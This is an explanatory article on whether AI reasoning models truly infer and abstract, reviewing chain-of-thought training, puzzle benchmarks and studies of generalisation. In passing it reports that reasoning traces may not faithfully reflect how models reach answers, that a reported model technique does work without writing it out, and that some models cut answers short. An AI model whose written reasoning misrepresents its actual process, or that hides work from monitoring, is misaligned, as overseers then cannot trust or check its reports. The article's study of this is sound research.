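# Do AI reasoning models infer and abstract, or only reproduce the surface of reasoning?

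## Reasoning models and what is in dispute

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long deliberation before it answers. Researchers call this text the model's trace, or its chain of thought. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the practice has since become so standard that Anthropic's strongest models no longer let users switch the deliberation off. Hardly anyone in the field disputes that the deliberation improves answers, but researchers disagree about why. The model may infer its answer from the steps and pick out what different problems have in common. Or it may reproduce the wording and patterns of written human reasoning and reach the right answer some other way.

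Both views start from the way a language model produces text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor for each pass through the network:

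$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each pass does roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that has to answer with its next token can use no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. But everything the model has written goes back in as input, so a result it writes down is available at every later point. *Why reasoning models will generalize*, an early 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, bases its optimistic case on this. A network that works one token at a time needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, and it can keep them in the text it is writing.

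### From prompting to training

At first, researchers used the prompt to get models to write out reasoning steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems before the question they wanted answered. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Ordinary prompting gives only the answer, 11. Wei and colleagues also included the working: 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27 when the example gives only the answer, but when the example includes the working, it writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

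They favoured the method partly because a problem with more steps can get more tokens, and so more computation. But they concluded that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, and that putting the intermediate steps into words seems to help too. They chose the name "chain of thought" because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process, and they left open which computations inside the model support an answer. Another paper, from May 2022, introduced an even simpler prompt, which told the model to think step by step. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

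Unlike earlier models, o1 did not need the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI gave few details about its training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave many more about its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

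The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. Until then, developers had mostly scored a model's attempts with a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. With verifiable rewards, a checking function scores them instead, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests.

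DeepSeek's purest version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model, meaning the language model as it stands before any training for reasoning. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and a reward for keeping to the format, and the procedure then compared the attempts with one another:

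$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage, which is positive for attempts that beat the group's average. If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 reach the right answer, those 4 each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other 12 each get about −0.6. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the comparison provides no training signal.

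DeepSeek's reward put no constraint on the reasoning itself, which matters for much of the later argument. An attempt with a false step still earns full reward if it ends in the right number, and every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped reach the answer. During this training, R1-Zero's traces grew longer and began to include re-checks, one of which opens "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek first trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of example traces in a conversational, human-like style, and later rewarded it for not switching languages halfway through. The readable, first-person style of R1's traces therefore comes partly from its developers' choices, and is weak evidence about how the model gets its answers.

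### What a trace looks like, and who gets to see it

Take an invented problem. Nadia bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 of them. How many rolls are left? A trace might run:

> Four trays with 12 rolls each, so 4 × 12 = 46. She sells 30, which leaves 46 − 30 = 16. Wait, let me check the multiplication. 4 × 10 is 40 and 4 × 2 is 8, so that's 48, not 46. Then 48 − 30 = 18.

The model then answers 18. Real traces are usually much longer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. This trace looks like someone catching a mistake, and perhaps the re-check did correct the answer. It's also possible that the network would have answered 18 anyway, and that training reinforced "wait, let me check" because the phrase happened to appear in attempts that reached the right answer. Reading the trace more closely won't show which explanation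 is correct.

Outsiders can't read the traces of the leading commercial models. When OpenAI launched o1, it chose to show users a model-written summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the raw text without training that text to be presentable. The other large developers do much the same. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The "thought summaries" described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions of the raw text. This is why so many experiments on traces use models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run, and why it is often unclear whether a finding applies to the strongest systems.

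The trace may also be a shrinking part of a model's deliberation. According to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it do some of its work without writing it out.

### One word problem, changed a piece at a time

Surface features are properties of a problem's wording, format or encoding, such as names, phrasing and notation, that could change without changing the task. In the rolls problem, the task stays the same if Nadia becomes Tomasz and the rolls become candles, or if 12 is written as "a dozen".

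If the numbers change to 7 trays of 15 with 40 sold, the method stays the same but the answer changes from 18 to 65. A model that gets this right has generalised, at least a little. Generalisation means success on problems that differ from the training examples in content, length, form or combination, and it comes in degrees. Solving a problem with six rounds of baking and selling takes more generalisation than solving the same problem with new numbers.

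If the problem also mentions that five of the rolls came out a bit smaller than the rest, there are still 18 left, because size doesn't affect the count. A solver that follows the rule "multiply the first two numbers, then subtract every number after that" gets the problems about Nadia and the 7 trays right, but now it subtracts the 5 and answers 13. This rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the cases at hand because of an incidental regularity but fails on other cases of the same concept. In this example, the regularity is that every number in the earlier problems was needed for the answer.

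Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned this kind of editing into a systematic test. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics questions with variables and generated 50 versions of each. For a separate set, they added irrelevant clauses. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but it is tempting to subtract the five smaller kiwis and answer 185.

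The method is sounder than the conclusion drawn from it, that language models don't reason logically. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the statistics behind the results for changed names and numbers. They also point out that the new numbers may be larger, so a model can choose the right method and still get the arithmetic wrong.

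Shortcuts are hard to spot because ordinary tests can't reveal them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position therefore agree on every picture, including new pictures made the same way, and give different answers only when somebody moves the stars. Animals use shortcuts too. The paper describes rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", so calling something a shortcut presupposes a concept that the solver was supposed to use.

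Abstraction means representing what different cases have in common so that it can be applied to new ones. The problems about rolls and candles both involve a stock built from equal groups, with some taken away. A solver that represents this structure can also work out how much is left in a tank after someone pours in 4 buckets of 12 litres and 30 litres leak out, even though the wording is almost entirely different. Solving the tank problem is evidence of abstraction but doesn't prove it, since a large enough collection of narrower rules might also solve it.

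### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about whether models "really reason" tend to run together three questions:

- Do the answers hold up on new problems?
- Do the written steps produce the answers?
- Is the model bound by what it has written?

A model could solve every variant of the rolls problem even if its network had already determined the answer, such as 18, before it wrote the first word of the trace. It would still answer 18 if the trace were replaced with a nursery rhyme. Such a model would give correct answers to new problems, but its written steps would have no effect on them.

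A different model works strictly from its trace. Given the clause about the small rolls, it writes 48 − 30 = 18, then 18 − 5 = 13, and answers 13. If an experimenter changes the written 13 to 14, the model answers 14. The written steps therefore produce the answer, but it is wrong because they follow the shortcut.

One objection to calling a trace reasoning is that a language model, however good its answers, is no more bound by what it writes than a spreadsheet is by its figures. A spreadsheet does well on the other two questions, since its intermediate cells produce the total and the total comes out right for whatever figures someone types in. But when a figure turns out to be false, people hold the accountant who signed the accounts to it, not the spreadsheet. By signing, the accountant took on what philosophers call a commitment, and now has to defend the figure or withdraw it.

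Each question needs its own evidence. Researchers test whether answers hold up by changing the problem, and test whether the steps matter by altering the trace while keeping the problem the same. Experiments can't fully settle whether a model is bound by its steps, because that depends partly on what counts as being bound. Much confusion comes from using evidence on one question to settle another, as when someone cites a new proof to show that the trace is an accurate record of the model's reasoning, or cites useless steps to show that the model can't generalise.

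### Who holds what

The interviews in Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* give a fair picture of the two camps. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view the trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It makes a correct-looking continuation more likely, whatever the words mean. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute grants that the deliberation improves results, but says that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it is unnecessary. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and at Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning even encourages faithful traces. On the other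 side, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model behind a celebrated geometry proof "is reasoning like a human would". He dismisses a well-known critical study, in which Apple researchers tested models on puzzles, as an artefact of models that are now obsolete. Interconnects gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on models resembling humans. If training teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, that skill should be useful well beyond the mathematics and code it was trained on.

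These researchers disagree less than their tone suggests. Kambhampati accepts that the models solve hard problems, and Bubeck is more interested in what they can do than in how they do it. Mitchell cares how they do it because, to trust an answer nobody can check, a user needs some assurance that the model reached it for the right reason. The real conflict is over what explains the models' successes. If Kambhampati is right, performance should fall as problems become less like anything in the training data, even when the model appears to know the method needed. If a model has learned the method itself, its performance should fall much less.

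## Generalisation to unfamiliar and harder problems

Researchers can test Kambhampati's prediction by giving a model problems that are less and less like its training data. But a problem can be unfamiliar in several ways, and failure means something different in each case.

If a model solves a problem and then fails when someone rewords it, its method depended on a surface feature. If it can reverse a word and capitalise a word, but can't do one after the other, it has probably learned whole routines instead of parts it can recombine. Failure on an entirely new task is the least informative, since no solver can carry out an operation that nobody has explained to it. Failure on longer problems is the hardest to interpret. A model that adds three-digit numbers but fails on thirty-digit numbers may have no general method of addition, or it may have one and make a mistake in one of the steps.

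### Letter strings and the "brittle mirage"

Large models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell which problems would be new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training their own models from scratch on an artificial task, in a set-up called DataAlchemy. Each problem consists of a short string of letters and a sequence of operations to apply to it. One operation, F1, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In a two-step problem, the model's whole reasoning trace is the string produced by the first operation, which it writes before the answer.

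The models solved every problem that used a pair of operations they had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1 and tested them on F2–F2. These models had seen both operations in both positions, yet they solved only 0.01% of the problems. They wrote the first step correctly every time but went wrong on the second. In one example from the paper, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then applied F2, as it always had in training, and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

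Swapping the order had the opposite effect. Models trained on F1–F2 got every F2–F1 answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order, but they wrote the wrong intermediate string every time. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation for which order does matter, models trained on one order got no answers right in the other. A few correct answers elsewhere were luck, because F1 and F2 happen to do the same thing to strings like ANAN.

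Changes of length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with three or five letters, and one of them, given the five letters IGLLQ, answered with only four letters. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on one-step and three-step problems. To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, and insertions reduced it the most. Some of this noise also changed the problem itself. In one example, the deleted token is the name of an operation, which turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem.

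They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, produced by memorised or interpolated patterns. They also prove a theorem, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The two $R$ terms are the model's average loss on test problems and on its $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ measures from 0 to 1 how far apart the training and test problems are. The theorem is correct but does little to support the conclusion. It sets only an upper limit on the test loss, so it allows a high loss on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict one. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the limit is at least $B$ and no longer constrains the loss. A model that had mastered both operations would also satisfy the inequality, so the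 evidence for a mirage has to come from the experiments.

### Do the results carry over to large models?

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They also fine-tuned two ready-made models on the letter problems, meaning that they trained them further on this data. These are the percentages of problems that each solved in full:

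| Test problems | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New pairing of known operations | 0.01 | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One operation never seen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both operations never seen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows were unavoidable, because neither a model nor a person could work out what F2 stands for having seen only F1. Only the second row counts against the models, and a network with 14 billion parameters did no better on it than a tiny one.

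But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one rigid exercise, so the general-purpose model's becoming narrowly specialised is not very surprising. Before fine-tuning, the large models had answered the problems at random. A more telling test would explain F1 and F2 in the prompt and ask a reasoning model to combine them. That is closer to how people use these models, and the model could write a long trace and check it, which DataAlchemy's one-string traces don't allow.

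Two further results suggest that narrow training caused the failures. When Zhao and colleagues mixed in a few examples of the missing kind, about one in 6,700, the models quickly learned to handle it. Models also handled new lengths better when trained on a range of lengths. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the set of familiar cases. That may be right, but a model that needs so few examples of F2–F2 has presumably already learned most of what F2 does. The study makes a good case that writing out steps doesn't by itself make a narrowly trained model generalise, but it is weak evidence about models with very broad training.

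### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models that people were actually using, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team, at Apple, chose four puzzles that it could make larger without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
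- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

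Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, mostly with up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. Shojaee and colleagues also ran Claude with its deliberation switched off, and compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. On small puzzles, the versions without deliberation did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

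The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then got shorter around the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a basic limit on how far deliberation scales. Training could also explain it, since a method like DeepSeek's can't teach a model to keep going on problems it always fails.

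Shojaee and colleagues also put pseudocode for solving Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following an algorithm should take less work than finding one, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics replied that the models had already learned this well-known algorithm, so the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got the same result.

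The second experiment is weaker evidence than it appears to be, because only the Hanoi pseudocode determines every move. With the Checker Jumping pseudocode, the model must try each piece in turn and back up at dead ends, so it still has to do all the searching. Only the Hanoi experiment therefore tests whether models can carry out a method they are given.

### Impossible crossings and long answers

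The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Claude Opus, according to its acknowledgements. Its strongest point is that Apple counted failures on unsolvable River Crossing puzzles against the models. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves these cases out. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple's prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one, and finding the shortest is much harder.

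Lawsen's other main objection is that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 discs need some 82,000 tokens, which is too many, and Apple has since dropped everything above 12 discs. But 8 discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites an output that breaks off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This would explain unfinished lists of moves but not illegal moves, and in the 8-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, Shojaee and colleagues found the first illegal move at around move 40 or 50.

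Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded in a small number of trials, using under 5,000 tokens. So the models have the method in some form. However, the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could produce it by the approximate retrieval that Kambhampati describes.

### How small slips add up

A solver can know a method perfectly and still fail on long problems. Suppose that it gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs is

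$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

The solver in the fourth column makes one slip in a thousand moves. It uses the same method at every size, but on a chart of accuracy by number of discs it would look competent at 8 discs and nearly helpless at 12, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves in which it can slip. A collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the method is missing. The solver's performance, which is its score, can fall while its competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure, stays the same.

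Supplying the algorithm shouldn't help such a solver either, because it already has the algorithm. It needs to make fewer slips, or to notice them and go back.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this account directly on a version of Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs labelled in random order, so that a memorised list of moves was no use. The models had to write the first $c$ moves. Their accuracy collapsed as $c$ grew, as it had in Apple's tests, and the decline fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate. The fit makes the slip account plausible but does not prove it, since other processes could produce a similar curve.

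Shojaee and colleagues reply to part of this. They ran R1 at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, and its performance still collapsed at 8 discs. With random draws it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the 8-disc puzzles, so unlucky draws are not the cause. But the network's own computation can also get a disc's position wrong, and temperature zero doesn't prevent that.

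Their data on where the errors occur are harder to explain by a constant slip rate. At a constant rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many discs there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. With only 25 attempts per size, some of this could be chance. If it isn't, the model makes more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, which one would not expect if it were following a fixed procedure.

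Slips also don't explain the failures on short puzzles. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and the models Apple tested mostly failed it, with Claude typically going wrong at about the fourth move. A solver that failed only through slips would have to get almost a quarter of its moves wrong to score as low as 5% on an 11-move puzzle. A more natural explanation is that these models had no working method for River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples because larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web. Kambhampati predicts this kind of dependence on training data.

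A better test would record what kind of mistake the model makes. Apple's simulator detects illegal moves but not legal moves in the wrong direction. *LEAD* (2026) has a more informative design. The prompt contains the optimal strategy, and the model writes both its next move and the resulting position. A wrong move then suggests a problem with the method, while a right move with a wrong position suggests an error in tracking the position.

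The distinction matters less to some researchers. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should "apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". A solver that has the method but completes the 10-disc puzzle 36% of the time does not meet that standard.

### Re-runs and newer models

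Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model no longer had to write a very long answer, but it still began to fail at around 8 discs. They conclude that output limits were only part of the problem. That seems right, but the model still had to get 255 moves right in a row, so their result doesn't show whether it lacked a method or made occasional mistakes that added up.

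Another of their experiments looks more like a failure of method. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as 4 discs, a puzzle that can be solved in 15 moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but shuffled discs back and forth without making progress.

The re-run produced much better results on River Crossing. Given only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the version in which the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Evidently, the difficulty did not come from the length of the solution. A written-out solution for 100 pairs is unlikely to be in any model's training data, so the result is decent evidence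 that the model can generalise to longer problems, even if the solution mostly repeats one simple cycle.

Bubeck blames the Apple results on a training quirk, and told Quanta Magazine that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." The interview contains no figures to support this, and Bubeck himself said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati thinks the Apple team found an "inference horizon", the point beyond which a model's training no longer lets it follow the steps. He thinks newer models can follow more steps before reaching it, mostly without having learned the underlying algorithm. Both men would therefore expect GPT-5.5 to solve larger puzzles than o3-mini, so better scores at the old sizes won't show who is right.

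Tests from 2026 give mixed results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine families of puzzles, and still reports a sharp collapse in performance as Tower of Hanoi grows. It attributes the collapse to small errors that compound because each added disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. GPT-5 Pro is older than the models Bubeck has in mind. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.0 Pro still performs well on block-stacking when the problem is disguised, and interprets this as a sign of genuine reasoning about the problem's structure. The disguise makes it unlikely that the model just recognised a familiar puzzle, but the paper's account of how the model solves the problem is less certain because it draws on Google's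 summaries of the reasoning traces.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on *HalluWorld*, a benchmark that includes small grid worlds with fires, floods and pressure plates. The model erred on 0.4% of questions about what was in plain view and 25.3% of questions about what would happen next under the rules of the world. Some of the harder levels include notice-boards with false information, so not all of these errors are failures to follow the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 did no better on the questions about what would happen next when thinking was switched on, getting 25.2% wrong, compared with 20.1% with it off. These tasks differ from Apple's puzzles but require much the same skill of applying rules and keeping track of the result. It would be premature to say that models from GPT-5.5 on have mastered it.

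In mathematics, carrying out a solution seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for GPT-5.5. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) separates finding an approach from carrying it out by giving the model a sketch of a correct solution. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 trials within the first block of reasoning and 168 within eight blocks. One of Anthropic's Opus models completed 113 within the first block and 153 within eight. When GPT-5.5 fails on these problems without the sketch, it is usually because it did not find the approach. Opus also had trouble carrying out the approach in many trials, but it completed most of these when given more blocks. By contrast, giving models the method for Apple's Hanoi puzzle made no difference.

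### Changed wording and changed stories

GSM-Symbolic changed the names in word problems and added irrelevant details. Researchers have since tried much larger changes. Liu and colleagues showed models the same grid world either as a list of objects or as a map drawn in text characters. GPT-5.5 got 1.1% of questions wrong with the list and 3.1% with the map, while the older GPT-4o got 6.8% and 13.6% wrong. The format still matters for the newer model, but using the map causes far fewer additional errors. On questions that involve rotation, however, every model's accuracy fell to nearly 0% with the map.

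Stories about what people believe make a harder test, because a small change can reverse the answer. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others theory of mind. In the classic false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the character comes back. A child who passes says the character will look in the old place. GPT-3 passed such tests but failed when a researcher made changes that seem trivial to people. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four reasoning models on stories with the same kinds of changes, newly written in case the published ones were in the models' training data. It also tested one of the models, Claude, with its thinking switched off.

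Almost all the models failed on two types of story. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and the question is where Adu will look. In its summary, Claude calls this "a classic false belief task" and answers that Adu will look on the chest. But the flower was on top of the chest, so Adu can see on coming in that it has gone. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene, and resist the idea that the models learned a misleading pattern from their training data. The second explanation fits at least as well, because the story closely resembles the classic test, and Claude named that test just before giving the answer that would be right for it.

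Longer reasoning does not always prevent this sort of error. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on theory-of-mind tasks longer traces went together with more failures. Capping the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the link is not only due to hard questions producing long traces. The paper also describes a shortcut in multiple-choice questions, where models work backwards from the options to justify one of them. Making the model reach its own answer before it compared the options helped.

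In the study by de Haan and colleagues, thinking did help Claude. Of the 14 altered questions, Claude without thinking got full marks on four, half marks on six and no marks on four. With thinking, it got full marks on the six it had half right, but still no marks on the last four. A model could earn half marks by correcting itself when questioned. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself, and Claude without thinking answered that Jake believes it contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues infer that thinking made the model more robust in finding solutions already within its reach, but did not add a new way of reasoning about minds.

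## New abilities or better use of old ones

Thinking helped Claude only with the stories it could already partly solve. The training of reasoning models may have a similar limit, since reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. It may only make occasional successes regular, or it may build up inferences that the base model could not have made.

### One success in many attempts

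To tell these apart, researchers let the base model try each problem many times. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts, it had the ability in some form, and training made it reliable. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ at each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The score on a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

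Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an estimator that has since become standard. The model makes $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and $c$ of them are right:

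$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain no right answer. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts are right and $k$ is 2. The 10 attempts form 45 pairs, 21 of which contain no right answer, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. The plain formula with $p = 0.3$ gives 51%.

A model can be ahead on one attempt and behind on many. Say a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. These are the average scores on the two problems:

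| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who asks only once, but the base model is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and easily recognise a right answer.

DeepSeek's training method suggests how a model could lose the ability to solve problem B. If the model's success rate on B is 2%, there is a 72% chance that all 16 of its attempts fail, in which case it learns nothing from the problem. Problem A nearly always provides a training signal, so most of the training strengthens whatever works on A. If B needs a different approach, the model may stop trying that approach.

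### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found such crossings in several families of models and with several training algorithms, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models did better when $k$ was large. They also examined perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a given model, and found that the base models could already produce the kinds of traces the trained models wrote. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

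Guessing may inflate the base models' scores, but it probably doesn't account for all the crossings. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues read some of the successful traces on hard problems. Guessing also affects their programming results less, because a random program rarely passes a set of tests.

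The claim that a solution was "already there" in the base model is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. With ordinary sampling, a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it could eventually produce any text, including any proof. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time, even though the base model could already do each step fairly often. Whether to call this a new ability or a better use of old ones is mostly a matter of wording, but experiments can test whether training gets a model to solve problems that the base model fails in any feasible number of attempts.

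### Longer training and new combinations

Prolonged reinforcement learning can sometimes give a model new abilities, according to a team at NVIDIA. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual. Such training usually penalises a model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. That penalty would eventually have limited the model's progress, so they periodically replaced the earlier copy with a newer one. The trained model beat the starting model over a wide range of $k$, the number of attempts allowed per task, and solved some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, training brought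 little or no gain at large $k$, which is broadly consistent with Yue and colleagues' view.

However, the NVIDIA team started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, not from a base model, so they compared some reasoning training with much more of it. Both models had the same distillation, so the extra abilities still came from the reinforcement learning, but R1's traces may have enabled the model to benefit from so much training.

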